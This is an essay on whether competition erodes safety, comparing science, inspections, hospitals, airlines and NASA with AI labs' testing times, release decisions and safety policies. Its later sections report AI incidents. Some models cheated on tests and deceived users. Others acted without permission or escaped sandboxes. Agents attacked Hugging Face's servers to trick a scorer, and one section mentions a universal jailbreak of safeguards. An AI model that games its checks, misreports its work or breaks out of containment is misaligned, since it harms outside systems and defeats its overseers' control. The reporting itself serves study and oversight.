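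Hill and Stein could not observe how much competition a biologist expected, so they predicted how often other scientists would cite each structure, using facts known in advance such as the species and the number of earlier papers on the protein. Promising proteins should attract more teams. They counted a race when a second team had submitted its version of a structure before the first team's became public. Proteins near the top of the ranking by predicted citations were in races about 10 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent near the bottom.

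In a sample of 16,215 structures from ordinary laboratories, biologists finished the promising proteins about two and a half months sooner than the less promising ones. The structures of the promising proteins were also 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, enough to move an average structure roughly to the bottom quarter.

Difficulty seems to explain little of the lower quality of work on promising proteins. Adjusting for protein size, a good predictor of how hard a protein is to solve, reduced the quality gap by only about 10 percent. The same scientists also did worse work on their more promising projects than on their other ones.

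Hill and Stein then looked at structural genomics groups, publicly funded consortia that set out to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups published papers on only about 20 percent of their structures, compared with more than 80 percent for other laboratories, so they had less reason to race. The quality of their structures also fell as proteins became more promising, but only by about 0.3 standard deviations. Hill and Stein attribute the remaining 0.4 of the decline at other laboratories to competition. For the least promising proteins, the two kinds of laboratory produced equally good structures.

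The true effect may be larger, because the genomics groups may also have raced a little. It could also be smaller if they avoided promising proteins that were difficult in ways the researchers could not measure. The groups took about seven months from collecting their data to submitting a structure, while other laboratories took about 20, largely because the groups seldom waited to write a paper.

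A survey experiment supports the explanation that competition causes the rush. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project, and randomly told them either that a rival was almost certainly doing the same work or that nobody was. Those told they had a rival expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. They also planned slightly fewer checks, scoring 3.4 percent lower for care, though the survey may understate this effect because people may not like to admit that they would cut corners. More than 8,000 scientists took part across a wider range of fields, and most fields showed the same pattern.

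In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) found that biology teams that come second receive 21 percent fewer citations. People therefore seem to hurry even when the loser keeps most of the reward. This matters for AI because many mathematical models of AI races assume a much larger gap between the winner's reward and the loser's.

Other teams later repaired most of the lost quality, but they took 3.1 years on average to publish the first improvement and usually had to start from scratch. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The range is wide because they had to guess which repeat structures were repairs. In the meantime, low quality can hold up other research. By a common rule of thumb, about 35 percent of the ordinary laboratories' structures were too coarse for designing drugs.

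Structural biologists once avoided racing each other through an informal custom. When a scientist announced that they had crystallized a protein, others usually left that protein alone. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved structures became scarcer, and biologists now keep their projects secret. This is a discouraging precedent for voluntary restraint among AI labs. Because there are fewer labs than biologists, they can more easily notice who breaks an agreement, but a lab that leaves one goal to a rival has few others of similar value to pursue.

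Some journals have tried to reduce the advantage of publishing first by promising to treat a paper that comes second like one that comes first. Hill and Stein see this as a possible remedy, but they do not call for less competition in general, since competition may also encourage scientists to work harder and share results sooner.

### The public and private genome projects

The Human Genome Project is a rare case in which a coordinated programme and a company worked towards the same goal at the same time. It began in 1990 as a 15-year, $3 billion plan to read the complete sequence of human DNA. About 20 research centres in six countries eventually divided the work.

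In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced a new company, soon named Celera, that would finish sequencing the human genome by 2001 at about a tenth of the public project's cost. The public project had been mapping the genome and sequencing it piece by piece. Celera planned to break up the whole genome at once, sequence the fragments and use computers to put them back together.

The public project's leaders responded within months by moving their completion date from 2005 to 2003 and promising a rough draft by 2001. They then moved the draft up to 2000. The two sides announced their drafts together at the White House in June 2000, and the public project declared the sequence complete in April 2003.

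Competition almost certainly made the first draft arrive sooner, although new sequencing machines helped too. It also led the public project to release a rough version first and then spend years improving it, as scientists also did with protein structures. The draft had nearly 150,000 gaps, while the finished version that the project published in 2004 had 341. The public project had the money and the mandate to finish the sequence, which a company that had already sold its product might have lacked.

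The public project's laboratories released new stretches of sequence online within 24 hours, under the Bermuda Principles that its leaders agreed in 1996. Celera used this data in its own assembly, but it sold access to its database, let academic scientists see only limited amounts for free, and restricted what people could do with the information. The public project was therefore helping a rival that gave much less back. Any AI lab would face the same problem if it published its methods while others kept theirs secret.

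The economist Heidi Williams measured how these restrictions affected later research in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013). Celera had sequenced some genes first and controlled access to them until the public project sequenced them again, which took up to two years. Williams compared these genes with others that had been public from the start, and also tracked each gene before and after Celera lost control of it. The restrictions reduced later research and product development, such as genetic tests, by about 20 to 30 percent.

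This is evidence about restricted access more than about rivalry. If Celera had been the only organisation sequencing the genome, its restrictions could have lasted much longer. The public project ended them by repeating the work and releasing the results freely. A public competitor can therefore make private research more open, though publishing everything is riskier when the knowledge is dangerous.

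The public project also reserved money to study the ethical, legal and social consequences of its work, such as how employers and insurers might use genetic information. James Watson, its first American leader, promised 3 percent of the National Institutes of Health's budget for the project. This share later rose to 5 percent, and Congress made that a legal minimum in 1993. No law required Celera to do the same. The minimum protected the money when the race began five years later, which suggests that the best time to set such a rule is before competition becomes intense. However, the rule did not require anyone to act on the findings.

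### Car inspections in New York

Competition can also make inspectors more lenient. New York State requires regular emissions tests for cars and licenses private garages to do them. The state fixes the price, so garages cannot compete by charging less. A driver mostly wants to pass, and a garage that fails the car may lose years of repair work. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that drivers whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

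Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million tests from 2007 to 2010 at 11,423 garages. Each extra rival within 0.2 miles raised the share of cars that passed by about 0.07 percentage points. Only 7 percent of cars failed, so each extra rival meant that about one in 100 cars that would otherwise have failed passed. The first rival made the most difference, and the pass rate kept rising up to about the sixth.

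Garages were not spread randomly around the state, so areas with many of them might have had cleaner cars or more skilled mechanics. Bennett and colleagues adjusted for each car's model, age, mileage and area, and found much the same effect. They also looked at 442 garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a police department or a university. These garages had no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby.

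The best evidence of cheating comes from a difference in the rules for older and newer cars. Mechanics can erase a car's fault records before a test, but this also resets several indicators, which become ready again only after the car has been driven for a while. The rules allowed two unready indicators on cars from model years 1996 to 2000 but only one on newer cars, which made it harder to cheat this way on the newer ones. Each extra rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones. A stricter test thus largely removed the effect of competition without reducing the number of rivals.

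New garages responded to competition more strongly than established ones. They could not attract customers with low introductory prices, and three quarters of them closed within two years. An AI company struggling to win its first customers may be similarly tempted to offer what more careful rivals refuse.

Car makers have cheated on emissions too. Volkswagen fitted its cars with devices that detected laboratory tests and changed how the car ran during them. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study that linked stronger competition among car makers to more cheating of this kind. In both cases, most of the harm fell on people who breathed the polluted air and had no part in the sale.

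### English hospitals

In January 2006, the National Health Service (NHS) began requiring family doctors in England to offer patients a choice of five hospitals. Until then, they had usually sent patients to the local one. The government also extended fixed prices to almost all hospital care, so a hospital earned more by attracting patients but could not compete on price. An online booking service showed waiting times, and a website later added information on infections and death rates.

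*Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2011) used the reform to estimate the effect of competition. Hospitals with several others nearby suddenly had to compete for patients, while isolated hospitals faced little more competition than before. The study compared changes over time at the two kinds of hospital, using data on 160 hospitals that each discharged about 68,000 patients a year. This comparison removes the effects of lasting differences between places, such as London and rural areas, and of improvements in medicine that helped all hospitals.

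Before the reform, death rates after heart attacks were higher where hospitals had more neighbours, but afterwards they were lower there. In the final results, 30-day survival after a heart attack was 2.3 percentage points higher at hospitals facing the most competition than at those facing the least, according to the American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016). There was a similar gap in deaths from all causes. Hospitals achieved this without a detectable increase in spending, and the researchers valued the lives saved at about $479 million a year.

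Few people choose a hospital during a heart attack, so hospitals probably improved their care overall to attract patients who had time to choose. Patients moved towards hospitals with shorter waits, fewer infections and better survival. The American Economic Association also mentions later research in which English hospitals with more competition were better managed.

Research on American hospitals is less consistent. Most of the studies that Gaynor and colleagues review found that competition improves care when prices are fixed, but one in the Los Angeles area found more deaths where there was more competition, and another found no effect. When hospitals can negotiate prices, competition can in theory make care better or worse. England allowed such negotiation in the 1990s, when buyers could compare hospitals' prices but knew very little about their quality. Carol Propper, one of the researchers,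 had earlier found that competition under those rules made quality somewhat worse, the opposite of its effect in England under fixed prices.

### Airline profits and accidents

Competition can also affect safety by reducing profits. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) compared the finances of 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986 with their accidents in the following year. An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4 percent fewer accidents. For an average airline of the early 1980s, that would mean a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

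That main estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance by the usual standard. But the link was stronger and clearer when Rose compared each airline with its own average, so it does not simply reflect good managers running companies that are both safe and profitable. The link seemed strongest among the smaller airlines, with no clear effect among the largest. Rose suggests that federal inspectors may have watched the largest airlines more closely, or that those airlines may have found it easier to finance safety when profits were low.

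Rose measured profits, not the number of competitors. A better test of competition came in 1978, when Congress let American airlines set their own fares and choose their own routes. Rose found no increase in accident risk after the change, although critics had feared that airlines would save money on maintenance. Federal safety rules and inspections stayed in place. Passengers and crews also had an interest in avoiding crashes, which airlines could not hide.

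BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* describes a later study of 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007, which found that airlines were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10 percent an airline was above or below its profit goal, its chance of an accident was 7 percent lower. Airlines may be more tempted to economise on safety when a small saving would let them reach the goal. If so, an AI company trying to meet a quarterly forecast could be more careless than one that expects its large losses to continue.

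Rose also found that higher profits were associated with more reported hazards among the largest airlines. Accidents are hard to conceal, but airlines have more discretion over whether to report smaller hazards. More careful companies may report more of what goes wrong, so an AI lab that discloses more incidents than its rivals is not necessarily more dangerous.

### Schedule pressure in a public programme

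NASA lost the space shuttle *Challenger* and its seven crew members 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986. Cold weather had stiffened a rubber seal in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through the joint. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch below 53 degrees Fahrenheit. NASA officials challenged this advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers and approved the launch.

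The presidential commission that investigated the 1986 Challenger accident found serious faults in how NASA decided to launch and criticised the pressure to fly more often. NASA had flown nine missions in 1985 and was aiming for 24 a year by 1990, although it lacked the spare parts and trained staff for that schedule. Earlier flights had returned with damaged seals, and managers had come to treat the damage as acceptable because nothing worse had happened.

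NASA faced some commercial competition before the Challenger accident in 1986. The shuttle carried satellites for paying customers, who could choose Europe's Ariane rocket instead, and NASA had promised low prices and frequent flights. After the accident, President Reagan ended most commercial satellite launches on the shuttle.

The loss of *Columbia* in 2003 is therefore a clearer example of schedule pressure without a commercial rival. A piece of insulating foam damaged a wing at launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing another seven people. Investigators found that NASA's determination to launch a section of the International Space Station by February 2004 had influenced how managers dealt with foam damage on an earlier flight. NASA had set this deadline to show the White House and Congress that it could control the station's costs and schedule.

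The two accidents show that a government agency can put its schedule before safety when its budget depends on meeting that schedule, though two cases are too few to show whether public programmes are more or less careful than private companies. A publicly run AI project with a promised completion date could face the same temptation. Whether a government AI project would be careful, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues hope, therefore depends on who sets its deadlines and whether its engineers can stop a release.

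### When competition helps and when it harms

The results from other industries look contradictory until one asks what customers wanted and who would suffer from poor quality.

| Field | What customers could judge | Who suffers from poor quality | Price | Outside control of quality | Effect of competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | Quality scores, but being first earns more credit | Mostly other scientists | None | Journals' standards | Lower quality |
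| New York car inspections | Whether the car passed | People who breathe the air | Fixed | Rules that were easier to evade for older cars | More leniency |
| English hospitals after 2006 | Waiting times, infections and survival | Patients | Fixed | National health service standards | Fewer deaths |
| American airlines after 1978 | Crashes, but not maintenance | Mostly passengers and crew | Free | Federal rules and inspections | No rise in accident risk |

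Fixed prices alone do not make competition safe. Prices were fixed in both England's hospitals and New York's garages, but competition helped more hospital patients survive and led garages to certify more polluting cars. When companies cannot compete on price, they try harder to give customers what they want in other ways, and many drivers wanted a certificate for a polluting car.

AI companies set their own prices and cut them to win customers. This makes buyers' ability to judge quality more important, because if they cannot judge it, a company can spend less on quality and undercut its rivals. For everyday reliability, AI resembles the hospital case, because businesses soon notice if a model writes faulty code or invents facts, and they suffer much of the harm themselves.

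Competition is much less likely to prevent harm to people other than the customer. A customer who wants a model with fewer restrictions is like a driver who wants a lenient inspection. A company that refuses may lose the sale, as Anthropic did with the US government. Customers also can't easily see how well a lab has tested for rare disasters.

In the protein studies, biologists rushed their work even though the Protein Data Bank scored every structure for quality, because being first did more for their careers than a high score. Publishing safety scores for AI models would therefore help only if customers or regulators cared about them enough to outweigh the advantage of an early release. The harm from a dangerous AI system may also be irreversible, unlike a poor protein structure, which other scientists could repair a few years later.

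Outside rules seem to have mattered most where customers could not judge safety for themselves. Airlines competed freely on fares under federal safety rules, and accident risk did not rise. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of airliner, but American law does not require any agency to certify a frontier AI model before its release. Aviation regulators could learn from decades of accidents, while AI regulators would have to set standards for disasters that have not yet happened.

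The New York study may apply most directly to outside assessors of AI models. Labs choose which assessors to admit, much as drivers choose a garage. If assessors had to compete for labs' business, those that gave favourable reports might get more work. A regulator could reduce this pressure by choosing the assessors itself. It could also require tests that are hard to manipulate, since New York's stricter rule for newer cars nearly eliminated the effect of competition.

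## How long models are tested and who decides on release

AI labs decide for themselves how long to test a model, which outsiders may examine it first, and when to release it. If competition makes them hurry, one sign should be shorter testing times. But labs publish few testing times, and the best-known claim about them comes from anonymous sources.

### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing. Its sources were eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). GPT-4, released in March 2023, was tested for six months, while testers had only days for a new model called o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The newspaper's sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google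 and xAI. OpenAI told the newspaper that it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation, and that it was confident in its methods.

Published documents fit this account only loosely. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 about seven months before its release, but did not say how long each expert had. OpenAI reported in its o3 system card that METR's testing lasted 15 days, while METR reported three weeks. Other testers may have had less time. These details come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a collection of testing times by the blogger miclchen, who used an AI model for the research and spot-checked the results.

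Some websites turn the newspaper's report into a percentage. For example, EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry* lists a "95%+ reduction" in testing time between GPT-4 and o3, citing only "FT sources". The figure probably comes from comparing one week with six months, which gives a cut of 96 percent. But this compares the whole testing period for one model with the shortest time that any tester reported for another. Using METR's three weeks instead gives 88 percent, but the comparison is no fairer. Such figures are useful only if they come with a source that measured both models in the same way.

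A better approach is to follow the same outside tester over several releases. The times below come from miclchen's collection. AISI is the UK government's AI Security Institute.

| Model | Release | Tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
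| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |

METR had more time with OpenAI's models in 2025 than in 2024, so testing times have not fallen steadily since GPT-4. But AISI's time with Anthropic's models fell from eight days to three working days. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that the company has tried to put caution before speed, but it gave these testers no more time than OpenAI did. Both companies may be under the same pressure, or short testing periods may have become normal. The sample is small and may be unrepresentative, because it includes only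 tests whose length someone disclosed.

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most serious risks. Of the models in the table, only GPT-5 comes close, since METR first received it four weeks before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that outsiders rarely get access more than a few weeks before release.

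The release of Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest documented case of a launch that went ahead while an outside tester still had questions. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received a first version 12 days before the launch. It gave no formal assessment because it expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop.

### What the number of days leaves out

A longer testing period lets testers design experiments for a particular model, repeat them and fix the ones that go wrong, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues explain in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). It also takes up the developer's staff time and can interfere with the release schedule. Charnock and colleagues add that testers need three things: time, information about the model, such as the developer's own test results, and enough access to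 the model itself. Most get "black-box" access, meaning they can send the model prompts and read its answers but cannot examine its internal workings or retrain it.

When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI let it read the model's unedited written reasoning and shared information about internal incidents. Even so, METR (2026) could not get a reliable result from its main test, which estimates the length of software task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Another week of the same tests would probably not have made the result reliable.

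In the case of GPT-5.5, access to the final version mattered more than the length of testing. In April 2026, AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak that got round the model's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

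OpenAI's point about automation is reasonable, since a computer can run thousands of standard tests overnight. Automation helps less when a model behaves in a way nobody planned for, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it cheated.

Labs also release models in smaller steps than they did in 2023, and a small update may need less new testing because much of what testers learned about the last version still applies. But OpenAI found that GPT-6.1 Astra, nominally a minor update, deceived users more than its predecessor did.

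Tests by different organisations can reach opposite conclusions. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI gave it very hard or impossible hacking tasks and checked whether it tried to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol had tried this in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date". Several weeks after the release, AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it had created fake identities to deceive software developers. Astra often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret. Still, OpenAI's tests might have missed this behaviour even if they had run for longer.

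### Delays and restricted releases in 2026

In several cases in 2026, a lab held back a product it could have sold. In April, Anthropic gave up sales by offering its Mythos model only to selected organisations. Its main rival, OpenAI, then served the customers who wanted such a model by releasing GPT-5.5 to the public, although AISI's tests suggested that it was nearly as good as Mythos at cyberattacks. OpenAI relied on safeguards to block dangerous requests.

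However, the restriction did not obviously hurt Anthropic with investors. Transformer reported that month that the company's valuation had reached $1 trillion on some markets for private shares. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that warnings about a dangerous model were also excellent marketing. He had an interest in saying so, but a restricted release can attract attention as well as lose sales.

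After its models broke into another company's systems in July, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. On August 7 it said that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its next model, Astra (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). "Critical" is the highest level in OpenAI's safety policy and requires stronger safeguards during development and before release. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the pause and the extra safety work had delayed the model by "a certain number of weeks".

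OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying customers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said that only a small group of testers would have access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities at first, and warned that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. The company had also held back its largest training run until August 28. The software developer Simon Willison noted that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Meta's newly released Muse Spark 1.3 both scored higher than Astra on Artificial Analysis' main index.

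On September 28, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest with users about what it had or had not done. She said it was also more likely to press on without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. Zeff called the decision a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety.

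The timing was bad for OpenAI. Its annual developer conference began the next day, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic, according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026). OpenAI had no new top model until GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, and by then Anthropic led Artificial Analysis' ranking.

Two other factors also limited OpenAI's losses from cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) points out that the company had launched two other models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, only a week earlier. OpenAI also planned to build later versions on the same base model, so most of its spending on training was not wasted.

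Delaying the model may also have served OpenAI's interests. An assistant that misreports its own work is a worse product as well as a more dangerous one. The company had also just admitted that its agents had accessed government websites without permission, so another accident would have been embarrassing. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that AI executives, under pressure over safety, were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. Jackson thinks the decision was unlikely to be a publicity stunt because investors were reacting badly to talk of safety problems.

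Whatever the motives, these decisions are hard to reconcile with the simplest race models, in which a company just behind a rival has the strongest reason to cut corners. OpenAI held its model back even though it was behind Anthropic on one major index. But outsiders hear about delays that companies choose to announce and seldom about models released over the objections of a company's own researchers, so the public record probably makes labs look more careful than they are.

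Jackson gives OpenAI credit but argues that no private company should make this decision, because the next company to face it may choose differently. He expects the companies that are behind (he names Google, SpaceX's AI business and Meta) to have the strongest reasons to ignore warnings. Outside testers cannot stop a release, because a company does not have to follow their advice. METR warned readers not to treat its work on GPT-5.6 Sol as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked some of its conclusions.

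### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and data. The agents ran mostly on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and partly on GPT-5.6 Sol. Their task was to exploit flaws in software, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the agents' full ability. It had put each agent in a sandbox, an isolated computer with no direct access to the internet.

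The agents found a way out through a service that supplied them with software. They used it to leave one another messages and to reach the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on every task. But they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating, and their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how to trick the scorer.

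OpenAI had several chances to stop this, according to its own technical report:

- **Late May:** an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- **June 27:** an alarm led staff to the hacking tests. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop them.
- **July 5:** staff discovered that agents had taken control of the software service. OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about and resumed the tests on July 7.
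- **July 8:** agents got back onto the internet by another route.
- **July 19:** another alarm led OpenAI to start shutting the tests down, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident to training, test design and weak supervision. Training had rewarded some cheating. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and agents working on these seldom gave up. They made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI already used automatic monitors to read its models' reasoning elsewhere, but not in these tests. It estimated that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. It also admitted that warnings had not reached the right people quickly enough.

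Other labs had similar problems. Anthropic and Meta reported that models had escaped from their test environments, according to Axios's *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions during its own hacking tests, most by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its models entered real outside systems. It had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

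### Whether anyone blamed haste

OpenAI's account of the causes does not mention haste or competition. A company facing lawsuits and new regulation has reason not to volunteer such an explanation, so the omission is weak evidence either way.

The outside investigation could not have shown whether hurry had any effect. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI without payment, according to beSpacific's copy of their statement (2026). Their agreement with OpenAI limited them to studying how the agents had behaved. It excluded the company's safeguards and its response to the incident, where any effect of hurry would be most likely to appear.

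Amodei writes that commercial incentives can make the risks of AI worse, and that every lab should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. But he offers no evidence that competition caused the incident.

Some of OpenAI's decisions look hurried, especially restarting the tests two days after finding that agents had taken over part of its systems. Staff may also have made these decisions because they did not understand what they were seeing, since the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board. The main model had no release date to meet, but competitive pressure could still have played a part because labs also compete over the speed of their internal research.

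METR has since called for deeper investigations into whether particular training runs encouraged the bad behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. The Decoder reported that these could take weeks or months. To find out whether haste played a part, investigators would also need to ask why people made their decisions. The commission that investigated the *Challenger* accident could question the engineers and managers who argued about the launch. An equivalent inquiry at OpenAI would need the messages from June 27 and July 7, the research schedule, and interviews with whoever decided to let the tests continue.

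### Records that could show the cause

Release dates and testing times can show whether testing has become shorter, but not why. In this section, only the Financial Times's anonymous sources directly link shorter testing to competition from rivals, and they were describing one company in one year.

Labs' internal plans would be much more informative. Suppose a lab schedules four weeks of tests, learns that a competitor will launch in two, and drops half of them. That would be strong evidence that competition shortened the testing, particularly if the same lab usually completed its plans when no rival was about to launch. To make this comparison, researchers would need the following for each release:

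- the planned and actual release dates, and when the lab learned of rivals' plans
- the tests it planned, and those it shortened or dropped
- when testers received the final version, what access they had and how many hours they worked
- who approved the release, and whether anyone objected

They would also need the same records for models that a lab delayed or abandoned. Otherwise they would miss the cases in which testing led a lab to hold a model back.

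Labs are unlikely to publish all this, because it would reveal their plans to competitors. Embedded evaluators could examine it confidentially, and there is some precedent. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer in March 2026; most outside testers had never had access to a developer's live internal systems. Several labs release new models every few months, so evaluators might need only a few years to collect enough cases for a useful comparison.

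## How safety policies spread between companies and how they were weakened

Outsiders rarely learn why a lab released a model when it did, but they can compare each version of its safety policy with the one before. These documents contain evidence that competition both spread safety policies and weakened them. From 2023 to 2025, a growing number of companies adopted policies like their rivals'. Several later loosened their most demanding promises, partly because rivals might not keep similar ones.

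### From one policy to twelve

The idea of a safety policy came from outside the large labs. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he worked with METR in 2023 to develop and pitch the idea. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed within a few months, and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

Also in May 2024, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such policies, and four more joined them later. By December 2025, 12 companies had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The later adopters included Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. All 12 described safeguards for released models, but fewer made the more commercially costly promises. Nine set conditions for holding back a release, and eight set conditions for halting development.

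### Recruits, customers and governments

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how a race to the top works at Anthropic. Many recruits choose the company because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. The leading company has the most influence of this kind, but he concedes that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field.

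This is plausible because labs compete hard for a small number of researchers. But Amodei gives no figures and names no practice that spread this way, and he has an interest in believing that his company improves the others. Rival labs' records of why candidates turned them down would be better evidence.

Governments may also have helped the policies spread. Anthropic and other companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July 2023, two months before Anthropic's first policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) acknowledges METR's ideas and British, European and American policy proposals as influences. Google DeepMind's policy appeared in the month of the Seoul summit, and nine of the twelve policies came after it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also links companies' policies to the promises they made at the summit.

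Imitation may therefore explain the first followers better than the later ones. Company policies also seem to have influenced governments. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes them as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Companies now have legal reasons to publish such policies, and OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to meet European requirements.

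Competition may also improve the tools companies use for safety work. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that pressure to release models gives companies a strong incentive to make those models behave well. His main example is Petri, an AI agent that puts another model through realistic conversations and tries to draw out deception, sabotage or flattery. A separate model scores the results, which gives developers a number to improve. During 2025, models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI kept improving in these audits.

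xAI was the exception, although it faced the same competition, so rivalry alone does not produce this improvement. Rinehart also has no comparison with labs that had no rivals. He wrote in April 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and he left open whether such tools could keep up with more capable models. His argument works best for faults that customers notice.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

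In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this line. OpenAI was not alone in reserving such a right:

| Company | Usual rule | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A model with "high" capability needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before release | OpenAI may adjust the requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
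| Anthropic, May 2025 | A model that passes a danger threshold needs the matching safeguards | Anthropic might lower them if a rival passes the threshold, or is about to, without equivalent protection |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A model that passes a danger threshold needs a recommended level of security against theft | Other security can be adequate if it matches what similar models have |

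GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* found that Meta, Microsoft and Amazon also indicate in their policies that they weigh the risk of their models against that of competitors' models.

The rationale for these clauses is that a company's safeguards prevent little harm if criminals can get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic wrote in a footnote to its 2025 policy that the extra risk from its own models would then be small. It promised to acknowledge the overall danger and to press the US government to act. OpenAI also set conditions for adjusting its safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

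Every company can reason this way. Suppose one lab releases a model without filters and two others then relax theirs. If the first lab later considers restoring its filters, it can argue that this would achieve little, because criminals could use the other two models. Safeguards could then stay weak across the industry. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival limits how far it could lower its own safeguards, but outsiders would need to know both companies' safeguards to check that promise.

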